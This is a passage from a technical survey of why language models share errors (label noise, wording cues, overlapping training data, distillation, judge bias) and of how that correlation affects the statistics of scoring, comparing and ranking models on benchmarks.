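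To measure how much correlation bad labels cause, researchers can have people relabel the items without seeing any model's answers, and include a random sample of items the models got right. The correlation caused by bad labels should then disappear. Some correlation clearly has other causes. Kohli's judges shared many errors even when scored against the majority of 100 human labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found correlated errors in the models' own yes-or-no answers even on simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", which had almost no labelling mistakes. The correlation on these statements was 0.28, compared with 0.24 on the dataset with the least reliable labels.

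### Cues in the wording

Models may also rely on the same shortcut. If a word usually appears with one label, models that look for that word can get most items right, but they will all fail on the same exceptions.

Inference datasets contain many such cues because of how people wrote them. For SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In an SNLI example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is a vaguer statement that at least three people are there. The neutral one adds a motive, that she sells the sticks to help support her family. A classifier that never sees the premise can learn that vague hypotheses tend to be entailed and that those with an added motive tend to be neutral.

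*Annotation Artifacts* tested this with a simple classifier given only single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypothesis. On both datasets, the classifier did much better than always choosing the most common label. In a later study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), BERT got 72% of SNLI items right from the hypothesis alone, while random guessing would get about a third.

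That study also had language models write new hypotheses. Classifiers trained on the human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's than on the human ones:

| Classifier, trained on SNLI hypotheses only | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on GPT-4's data |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, which counts words | 64% | 82% |
| BERT | 72% | 88% |

GPT-4 therefore associates much the same wording with each label as the crowd workers did. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models seem to share these associations. Models may use the same cues when they classify, but the experiment only tested how they write hypotheses.

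If cues cause the shared errors, the models' wrong label should often match the label a hypothesis-only classifier predicts. *HypoNLI* (2020) describes a related test that splits the items into an easy set and a hard set. The gap between a model's accuracy on the two sets measures how much the model relies on the hypothesis alone. But hard items may also be ambiguous or mislabelled. A cleaner test would reword the hypothesis to remove the cue without changing whether it follows from the premise.

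The question format can also cause shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the models answered "yes" too readily when asked whether a claim was true. On average, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims. This fell to 13.3% when the researchers raised each model's threshold for "yes" so that it accepted as many claims as the classifier trained on its activations. More than half of these shared errors therefore came from a common tendency to say "yes".

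A preference for particular answer letters seems to be a smaller problem. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options in multiple-choice questions for 24 models. After overall skill, the largest shared pattern followed the letters rather than the content of the answers, but little of it remained without one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

### Overlapping training text

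Developers all train large language models on text from the public web. If that text often repeats a mistake, or mentions two things together more often than the facts justify, models from different companies can learn the same false association.

Most of the evidence on why models from different families make the same errors is indirect. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four families about 300 writing systems. The models' answers were wrong in nearly the same directions and by similar amounts. The study attributes this to the web text they share, on the grounds that they otherwise differ in almost every respect. But the models also share a general design and similar training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

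*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and lists overlapping training data as a possible cause. These correlations are less impressive than they look. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Suppose half the events happened, and two forecasters gave probabilities around 0.5 that were unrelated to each other and to the outcomes. If the standard deviation of the forecasts was 0.25, the errors would correlate at

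$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.0625} = 0.80$$

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.0625 that of each forecaster's probabilities.

Goel and colleagues compared Falcon Mamba with a transformer from the same developer and two transformers from other developers, all of similar accuracy. Transformers, the design used by most language models, relate each word directly to the earlier ones. Falcon Mamba instead carries forward a running summary of the text.

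| CAPA between | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama; Mistral | 0.02; 0.01 | 0.07; 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama; Mistral | 0.04; 0.02 | 0.17; 0.16 |

Before instruction training, the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different designs, as one would expect if training data mattered more than architecture. After instruction training, the most similar models were transformers from different developers. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data, and the trend towards similarity was also steeper among instruction-trained models. However, the table includes too few models to separate the effects of architecture, data and confidence.

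Instruction training may mostly bring out preferences that a model already has. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained Llama-3.1 8B on about 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The model then clearly favoured certain metaphors for most of the topics they tested. When they added a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich to the training data, 48% of the model's metaphors for time still compared it to a river. The model needed five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor to learn it.

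This suggests that the preferences come from pretraining, but Fortier and colleagues found that a phrase's frequency in the pretraining text doesn't predict them on its own. Their study looked at how varied one model's writing is, so the link to classification errors in different models is only an analogy.

Training similar models on separate collections of text and comparing their errors would directly test whether shared pretraining text causes shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports a very small version of this test, which separated the training data of classifiers that read the models' activations, but not of the models themselves. Training the two models' classifiers on different halves of the labelled data lowered the error correlation by 0.043 for one type of classifier and didn't lower it for the other. Sharing labelled examples therefore contributed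 little, but the experiment doesn't show how much shared pretraining text contributes.

### Test items seen in training

GLUE's labelled validation sets have been public since 2018, so newer models may have been trained on them. Memorised items create correlation mainly through shared successes. Suppose two models have memorised the same half of a benchmark and get all of it right. On the other half, each is right 70% of the time, independently of the other. Their phi coefficient is 0.18, because both make errors only on the half they haven't memorised.

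*BenchMarker* (2026) searched the web for benchmark questions and used a language model to judge whether the resulting pages contained them. Models tended to be more accurate on the questions found online. Memorisation could explain this, but a question can be online without being in the training data, and material that many websites cover may also be easier.

Mislabelled items are a better test of memorisation, because a capable model that hasn't seen the answers will tend to contradict a wrong label, while a model that has memorised the label will reproduce it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the labels the paper had identified as wrong, while comparable models agreed with 38%. The paper treats this as a sign of contamination or of tuning to the benchmark.

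Models that had memorised the original MNLI labels would make the same errors on items where the new majority label in ChaosNLI is different. Comparing the judge panels' shared wrong answers with the original labels would show how many of them memorisation could explain. But a match could also mean that the models and the original annotators read the sentence the same way, so confirming memorisation would require newly written items.

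### Training on other models' outputs

Developers often train new models on text written by existing ones, which can pass on their habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of two models wrote an answer, and it was right 96.5% of the time. After both models were trained on the same synthetic data, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, close to the 50% from guessing. Another classifier, which had never seen answers from Grok, attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Grok may have learned from ChatGPT, or both might have learned the same style elsewhere.

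Training on another model's output affects more than a model's style. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) studied how models use software tools to complete tasks, and found that training a model on Claude Sonnet 4.5's output raised one measure of its similarity to Claude from 0.59 to 0.72.

An experiment by Goel and colleagues comes closer to showing how errors spread in text classification. They fine-tuned small models on correct labels, then trained larger models on the labels the small models gave to new examples. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on correct labels. The 15 tasks all had two possible labels and included SST-2, sentiment in tweets and an inference dataset.

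One version of the larger model was trained on correct labels and another on the small model's labels. On test items that the small model got wrong and the version trained on correct labels got right, the version trained on the small model's labels was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the small model's error the other 28.1%. Some of this repetition was chance, since training on a different half of the data changes about 10% of predictions, and probably more on difficult items. The version trained on the small model's labels also learned from its strengths, getting 42.2% of items right where the small model was right and the version trained on correct labels was wrong.

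Such training may explain some very similar pairs of models, but developers rarely disclose enough for anyone to check. In the HELM data, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They knew of no public connection between the models. Similar training data alone is unlikely to produce such a close match, so one model may be built on the other.

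If one model has learned from another, it should become more similar to that teacher in particular. *When Agents Look the Same* therefore also compared its trained model with DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training. Overlapping web text, by contrast, should make a model more similar to many others at once.

### The same tempting wrong answer

Better models may also make the same errors because they have ruled out the obviously wrong answers. If two weak models both miss a four-option question and choose at random among the three wrong options, they will pick the same one a third of the time. Stronger models that can rule out two of the wrong options will always pick the same one when both are wrong. They will also agree more often if they mostly choose the same tempting option. The rise in agreement with accuracy that Kim and colleagues found could therefore occur even if the models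 shared no training data.

*ADAGE* (2026) tested this with analogy questions whose wrong options were designed to vary in how tempting they were. On the Arabic questions, the near-matches accounted for 34.4% of errors and the least related options for 26.9%. The difference was larger for more capable models, reaching 16.2 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B. On the Amharic questions, where the models were close to guessing, there was almost no difference.

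*ADAGE* also reports that, even in Amharic, more than half of the wrong answers to a question fell on the most popular wrong option, compared with the one third expected from an even spread. That comparison makes chance agreement look like convergence, because if three models choose at random among three wrong options, the most popular one will receive 63% of their answers on average.

Models can choose the same wrong answer when it fits a strong association, even though one detail in the question rules it out. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight model configurations on 2,925 questions of this kind. At least one configuration was wrong on each of 1,489 questions, but all eight were wrong on only ten. In those ten, the wrong option fitted a familiar association, while the correct answer depended on a stated fact that ruled that option out.

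Recent models from different companies also seem to choose the same wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option more often than their preferences for particular letters would predict. The difference was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, which shared only 12 errors with GPT-4.1. Some of the shared "errors" may be correct answers, since all four models answered D on one question whose key is B.

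Models don't always make the same errors. On the visual puzzles in *Mind's Eye* (2026), their wrong answers were spread about evenly across the options, while people tended to choose the options designed to mislead. The models may not have understood the puzzles well enough for those options to mislead them.

A two-label task such as RTE or SST-2 has only one wrong answer per item, so stronger models can't become more alike by ruling out other wrong answers. They can still become more alike if they keep missing the same items. Kohli's most accurate judges fit this pattern.

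### When a model grades the benchmark

Developers sometimes use a strong model to label a new test set or to judge answers directly. If that model shares errors with the model being tested, the evaluation will count some wrong answers as correct.

Suppose a judge is 80% accurate on 1,000 four-option questions. It grades two models, A and B, that are each 70% accurate, and marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own answer. Model A's errors resemble the judge's more than model B's do.

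| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both model and judge right | 650 | 590 |
| Model right, judge wrong | 50 | 110 |
| Model wrong, judge right | 150 | 210 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 90 | 45 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 60 | 45 |
| True score | 70% | 70% |
| Score from the judge | 74% | 63.5% |

The judge marks 90 of model A's wrong answers as correct and 50 of its right answers as wrong, so A's score is four percentage points too high. It marks only 45 of model B's wrong answers as correct and 110 of its right answers as wrong, so B's score is 6.5 points too low. On a two-label task, the judge would accept a model's answer to every item that it and the model both got wrong. With the same numbers of errors, A would score 80% and B would score 68%.

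Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer or architecture as the judge. These judges generally overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same developer or family. They underrated more accurate models because they marked a better model's correct answer wrong whenever their own answer was wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions were correct, without showing the judges the reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

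Across 39 graded models, the judges' scores correlated with CAPA similarity at 0.84 on average. Much of this was because more accurate models get higher scores and also tend to be more similar to the judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for each. The adjustment used accuracy on the multiple-choice version, so it may have missed differences in how well models answer without options. Goel and colleagues also note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores, since they couldn't make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

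Kim and colleagues recommend using human-labelled data to measure the error separately for each combination of judge and model. A single correction for the judge wouldn't work in the example above, because model A's score needs to fall by 4 points and model B's needs to rise by 6.5.

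## What correlation does to scoring, comparing and ranking models

A judge that makes the same errors as the models it grades can distort their scores. When the labels come from a fixed answer key, shared errors don't change how precisely a benchmark measures one model. They make it easier to tell two models apart and to rank many of them, and they slow the rate at which a test set becomes less reliable as researchers reuse it. They are a problem when we generalize from a handful of models to language models as a whole.

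### Scoring one model

Most readers of a benchmark score care about more than the particular items in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the accuracy on the whole pool. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independently sampled items, it is

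$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model gets 90% of SST-2's 1,821 test items right, its accuracy has a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 88.6% to 91.4%.

No other model appears in this formula. Two items can correlate at 0.99 across models and still be two independent observations of one model. The item correlation describes how results vary from model to model, while the standard error depends on how one model's results would vary with a different sample of items. The redundancy that Vivek and colleagues found in GLUE therefore doesn't make any single score less precise than its item count implies.

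When we care only about the items in the test, the score of a classifier that always gives the same label to the same text has no uncertainty, because a second run will produce the same score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the test items benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the wider pool of items generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

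Generative models add more noise because they may answer the same item differently each time. When answer probabilities are available, Miller recommends scoring each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. In an example where these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cuts the variance of the score by two thirds compared with grading one sampled answer. The resulting score estimates how often a randomly sampled answer is right, which can differ from how often the most probable label is right.

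The formula fails when items come in groups. If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller's correction adds up the products of the deviations from the mean score for every pair of items in the same group:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i \neq j \in g}(s_i - \bar s)(s_j - \bar s)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\bar s$ is the mean score and $g$ runs over the groups. Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models on two reading comprehension tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages.

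| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error ignoring groups | Standard error with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 questions | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's 9,622 questions estimate a model's score only about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would. Kish's formula applies here too, with items from one source in place of models. If each source supplies $m$ items, and one model's results on two items from the same source correlate at $\rho$, the variance of the score is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the items were independent.

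*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this rule on mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, one model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from sample to sample. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was 0.74, so the rule predicts that the standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.74} = 2.8$. The actual factor was about 3.5, because the samples from 100 templates included much of the available pool and so varied unusually little. Grouping matters less when problems from the same source differ more from each other. For coding tasks from the same software project, the typical correlation was only 0.03.

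MNLI items are also grouped, since each premise comes with three hypotheses, usually one for each label. A correlation of 0.1 within these groups would raise the standard error by about 10%. The correlation could also be negative, because a model that favours "entailment" tends to get one item right and two wrong in each group, so its score varies less than the formula for independent items implies.

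The usual interval is too narrow for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items. With 100 items, a nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 20 items of a test right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which in this example runs from 84% to 100%, or a Bayesian one, which is almost identical. On tests with thousands of items, the choice makes little difference.

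An interval that correctly accounts for the choice of items still leaves out other sources of error, such as prompt wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same items, some of the luck in the choice of items cancels out of the difference between their scores. An unusually easy set of items, for example, raises both scores but barely changes the difference. More of the luck cancels when the models' errors are more alike.

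To see how much, give each item a value of 1 if only model A gets it right, −1 if only model B does, and 0 if the models are both right or both wrong. The average of these values is the difference in accuracy. If A alone is right on $b$ items and B alone on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$. The average of the squared values is $(b+c)/n$, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance per item. The standard error of the difference is therefore

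$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

The $b+c$ items that exactly one model gets right are called discordant, and the formula depends only on them and $n$. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that the precision of a comparison depends on the share of items that are discordant, not on how hard the benchmark is.

If model A scores 91% and model B scores 90% on the same 1,821 items, and their errors are independent, they would have different results on 17.2% of the items, or about 313. If their results agree on 96% of the items, they differ on only about 73.

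| Agreement | Discordant items | Standard error of the difference | Items needed for the same precision with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82.8% (independent errors) | 313 | 0.97 points | 1,821 |
| 93% | 127 | 0.62 points | about 4,500 |
| 96% | 73 | 0.47 points | about 7,800 |

At 96% agreement, the test compares the two models as precisely as one about four times larger would if their errors were independent. A's one-point lead is therefore 2.1 standard errors instead of 1.0. But the comparison depends only on 73 items, about 46 that only A gets right and 27 that only B gets right, so a few wrong labels among them could change the conclusion.

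When two models are about equally accurate, pairing their results multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-\phi$, where $\phi$ is the phi coefficient. At 96% agreement, $\phi$ is 0.77, so pairing removes 77% of the variance. At the average $\phi$ of 0.39 among Kohli's nine judges, it would remove 39%.

An agreement of 96% is fairly high for models with these accuracies. Card and colleagues used the test predictions of ten leading GLUE models to fit a line that predicts agreement from accuracy. For this pair, the line predicts about 93% agreement, which would make A's lead only 1.6 standard errors.

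McNemar's test uses the discordant items directly. If the two models are equally accurate in the wider pool, each discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For 46 against 27 it is 4.9. With independent errors, the same lead of 19 items might come from a split of 166 to 147, and the statistic would be 1.2. When there are few discordant items, the exact coin-toss probabilities are better. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses them below 25 discordant items and a slightly corrected version of the formula above that.

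Two accurate models compared on a small test can easily have that few discordant items, meaning items that only one of them classifies correctly. Two models at about 97% accuracy on SST-2's 872 validation sentences each miss about 26. If they share half of those misses, 26 items are discordant, and one model must classify at least 19 of them correctly for the difference to be significant. That is a lead of 1.4 percentage points, nearly half of either model's error rate.

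### What a test can detect

An observed one-point lead can be significant even when the test would often miss a true one-point lead. Researchers usually want a test with 80% power, meaning that it would find a real difference in 80% of samples. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a handy approximation for the smallest difference that meets this standard at the 5% level, where $d$ is the share of discordant items:

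$$\text{smallest detectable difference} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 1,821 items and 96% agreement, the smallest detectable difference is 1.3 points. A true one-point lead would produce a significant result only about 57% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, the smallest detectable difference would be 2.7 points.

Card and colleagues did this calculation in 2020 for GLUE, then the main leaderboard for such models. They took the smallest improvement over the best model of May 2020 that each test set could reliably detect, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

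| Dataset | Smallest detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, new genres | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On SST-2, a new model had to make at least 19 fewer errors than the best model's 51 for the comparison to have adequate power. Most of the papers claiming improvements didn't report a significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power, and that about half would have been significant.

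Tests with low power also exaggerate the differences they detect, because a small lead is significant only when the sample happens to overstate it. In an example from Card and colleagues, one model is truly two points better than another, and the two agree on 90% of 500 items. The test detects the lead only 25% of the time, and when it does, the measured lead is on average nearly twice the true one. If the models agreed on 97.5% of the items, 500 items would give the test enough power.

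Even with high agreement, though, a very small test can't detect small differences between models. *PolyRoute* (2026), a text classification benchmark in twelve languages, has a test split of 322 items, and its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of them. At a stricter 1% significance level, the smallest detectable difference is also 3.6 points, or about 12 items. To reach it, one system would have to be right and the other wrong on nearly every item where they disagree. The largest gap among the five was 2.8 points, below the detectable 3.6.

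Agreement between two models also makes it easier to show that they are equally good, which a developer might want to do after compressing a model to reduce its running cost. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses an equivalence test, which succeeds when the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within a chosen margin. For a margin of two points, 80% power and no true difference, the standard formula requires about 860 items if the two versions disagree on 4% of them, and about 3,700 if they disagree on 17%.

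### Comparisons between current models

For large language models, the gain from pairing is moderate and surprisingly consistent across benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. On most of them, the standard error of the difference between two models of similar accuracy was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If the models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times as large as that of one score. By the relation above, roughly equal standard errors correspond to a phi of about 0.5. Wang suggests that the results are this consistent because developers train similar models on similar data.

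Much of the noise that remains after pairing comes from models answering the same question differently on different runs, so averaging over several answers per question helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by about 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging over many answers per question reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. A classifier that returns the same label each time it sees a given text benefits only from pairing.

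With more than two models, testing every pair raises the chance of a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, with accuracies from 24% to 29%. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.3. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly with or without pairing, but only three still did after correcting for the 15 comparisons.

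The correction matters because the chance of a false positive grows with the number of comparisons. Four equally good models give six pairwise comparisons, and if these were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the chance was 19% because the comparisons overlap.

None of these tests accounts for random variation in training. They compare two finished models, but a paper usually recommends the method that produced one of them. Zhong and colleagues' BERT models, which differed only in their random seed, disagreed on about 8% of MNLI items. To show that a method is better, researchers have to train several models with each method and compare the averages.

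### Ranking many models

A ranking is useful if it would be much the same on another set of similar items. Reliability measures this as the share of the variation in scores between models that reflects stable differences rather than the choice of items. It equals the expected correlation between the models' scores on two sets of similar items.

Give every item's column in the response table a variance of 1, and let every pair of columns correlate at $r$ across models. The average of $n$ columns then has a variance of $[1+(n-1)r]/n$, by the same algebra as for votes. The averages of two separate sets of $n$ items have a covariance of $r$, because every item in one set correlates at $r$ with every item in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910:

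$$\text{reliability} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Items | r = 0.3 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 872 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

At $r = 0.3$, 30 items rank the models almost as reliably as 872, so most of the 872 are redundant for ranking. They are redundant, and the total score is reliable, because each item orders the models in roughly the same way and the differences between items average out. If the items had nothing in common, none would be redundant, and the total score would poorly predict how the models would do on a new set of items.

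The Spearman–Brown formula equals $r$ multiplied by the effective number of votes, so the same correlation can make a panel look reliable or redundant. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) had judges from five model families rate other models' behaviour. The judges' ratings had an average correlation of 0.565, from which the paper estimates that the panel's combined rating has a reliability of 0.84 to 0.87. The formula for votes would treat five judges with that correlation as equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones. The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything the judges have in common as signal, whereas the formula for votes applies to errors, where everything in common is a loss. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the judges share signal or error.

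Items can also share something undesirable. The three invented models that ignored the text and were biased towards "positive" to different degrees would get perfectly reliable scores on a test containing only positive reviews, but their ranking would reflect the strength of that bias.

Because item correlations are lower among models of similar ability, a ranking of such models is less reliable. Imagine a test whose items are all equally hard, and a group of models whose true accuracies average 90% with a standard deviation of $s$. Then

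$$r = \frac{s^2}{0.9 \times 0.1}$$

If $s$ is 10 points, $r$ is 0.11 and 872 items give a reliability of 0.99. If $s$ is one point, $r$ is 0.001 and the reliability is 0.49, so about half the variation in scores is luck. Real tests are somewhat more reliable than this, because their items vary in difficulty, and items that all models get right or all get wrong add no noise to the ranking. But a reliability computed from a mixture of weak and strong models, like the 87 rows in the GLUE study, is weak evidence of how well the same items rank the top five.

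Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the data in half at random, correlating the two halves, and applying the formula with $n = 2$, which gives $2r/(1+r)$. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) split repeated trials instead of items. It measured how much irrelevant text in the prompt changed a model's accuracy on each MMLU-Pro question. The halves correlated at 0.73 on average, which implies a reliability of about 0.84, so each model had a stable set of questions on which the irrelevant text affected it. Yet these sets had almost nothing in common between models. Noise can't explain this, because at these reliabilities a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. Evidently, models that miss the same questions can still be affected by irrelevant text on different ones.

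### Reusing a test set

GLUE's developers and users tested many models on the same items, as researchers do with most successful benchmarks. If we test many models and keep the one with the best score, part of its lead will be luck. For 20 models that each have a true accuracy of 90%, tested on 1,821 items, the top score would be about 1.3 points too high on average if their errors were independent. If their errors correlated at 0.75, it would be only about 0.7 points too high, because most of the luck would raise or lower all 20 scores together.

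In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed that similarity between models is one reason popular benchmarks last so long. They examined 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

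They then calculated how many models researchers could test and still expect every score to be accurate. The standard calculation adds up each model's separate chance of an inaccurate score. For models with 75.6% accuracy, it guarantees that about 257,000 can share the test set with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. But similar models tend to get inaccurate scores together, so adding up their chances overstates the risk that at least one score is inaccurate. Allowing for 85% agreement between each pair of models raised the guaranteed number about fourfold.

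Under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and makes independent errors on the rest, far more models could share the test set, about 100 million. ImageNet models don't quite meet this assumption, because their errors are also correlated on the harder images. Mania and colleagues expect this correlation to raise the limit further.

These figures apply when researchers choose the models before seeing any scores. In practice, they adjust each new model based on earlier results, which can in theory make a test set unreliable much sooner. Mania and colleagues also examined models from an automated search that adapted to earlier results on a smaller image benchmark. Twenty of these models, with an average accuracy of 96.8%, agreed on 97.5% of images. Accounting for this agreement raised the number of testable models about tenfold.

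Evidence from new test sets suggests that ordinary reuse of a test set does little damage. A group that included two of the same authors built new versions of two image benchmarks. Accuracies generally fell, but models that did better on the old versions also did better on the new ones. Mania and colleagues left open whether text classifiers are similar enough to get the same protection. The agreement they found corresponds to an error consistency of about 0.6. Kohli's panel has a lower error consistency, so the effect would be weaker there.

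In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026), Allouah and Duchi argue that the durability of past benchmarks may not carry over to benchmarks with several scores. An earlier explanation for that durability was that developers react only to clear improvements on the best result so far. If so, a leaderboard with one ranking reveals little about its hidden labels, because new records are rare, and the number of test items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, $k$.

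When a benchmark has several tasks and users can weight them as they like, many more submissions can rank first under some weighting. Each new leader reveals a little more about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of tasks until it reaches the order of $\sqrt{k}$, at only about $\log k$ tasks. For a fixed number of tasks, it still grows logarithmically with $k$.

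They also attacked copies of four language model benchmarks. Each submission was a rule that randomly assigned each question to one of two existing models. They kept the rules that scored well and combined them by majority vote into a final entry. With 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, this entry often ranked first on the reused items but never on held-out ones.

| What the leaderboard reveals | Average share of attacks with a false winner |
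|---|---|
| Overall score, only when it sets a record | 49% |
| Score on each task, unless an earlier entry is at least as good on every task and better on one | 95% |

Similarity between models limits this attack as well. Sending a question to one model instead of the other changes the score only if exactly one of them gets it right, and Allouah and Duchi chose pairs for their different strengths. If two models agreed on 96% of items, the attacker's choice of model could affect the score on at most 4% of them. Allouah and Duchi don't know how often the problem arises in normal development, and they name model similarity as one possible reason it might not.

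### From several models to models at large

Many papers test a claim about language models on several models and report that it holds for all of them. For example, a paper might find that nine models all do worse on sentences with a negation. These nine results are weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be, because the models were tested on the same items and share much of their training.

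Correlation between models that answer the same items makes their average accuracy much less precise. Kohli's nine judges answered the same 1,000 MNLI items with an average accuracy of about 68%. If the 9,000 answers were independent, the standard error of that average would be 0.5 points. With a phi of 0.39, the nine models give only as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.0 points, compared with 1.5 for a single model. Adding more similar models could never bring it below 0.9, so after the first few models, adding items helps more.

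Correlation also weakens the evidence from models agreeing on the direction of an effect. If negation makes no real difference, and each model's measured effect depends only on which sentences happen to be in the test, nine independent results would all have the same direction in one test out of 256. If the measured effects correlate at 0.5, this would happen in one test out of five.

New items solve that problem, but the models are still similar. Training on the same web text, or on one another's output, could give all nine a weakness that a differently trained model would not have. To allow for this, *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) describes its eight models as about five training lineages, partly because two of Google's models share training data. That count is a judgement and may still be too high, since models from different developers are often nearly as correlated as those from the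 same one.

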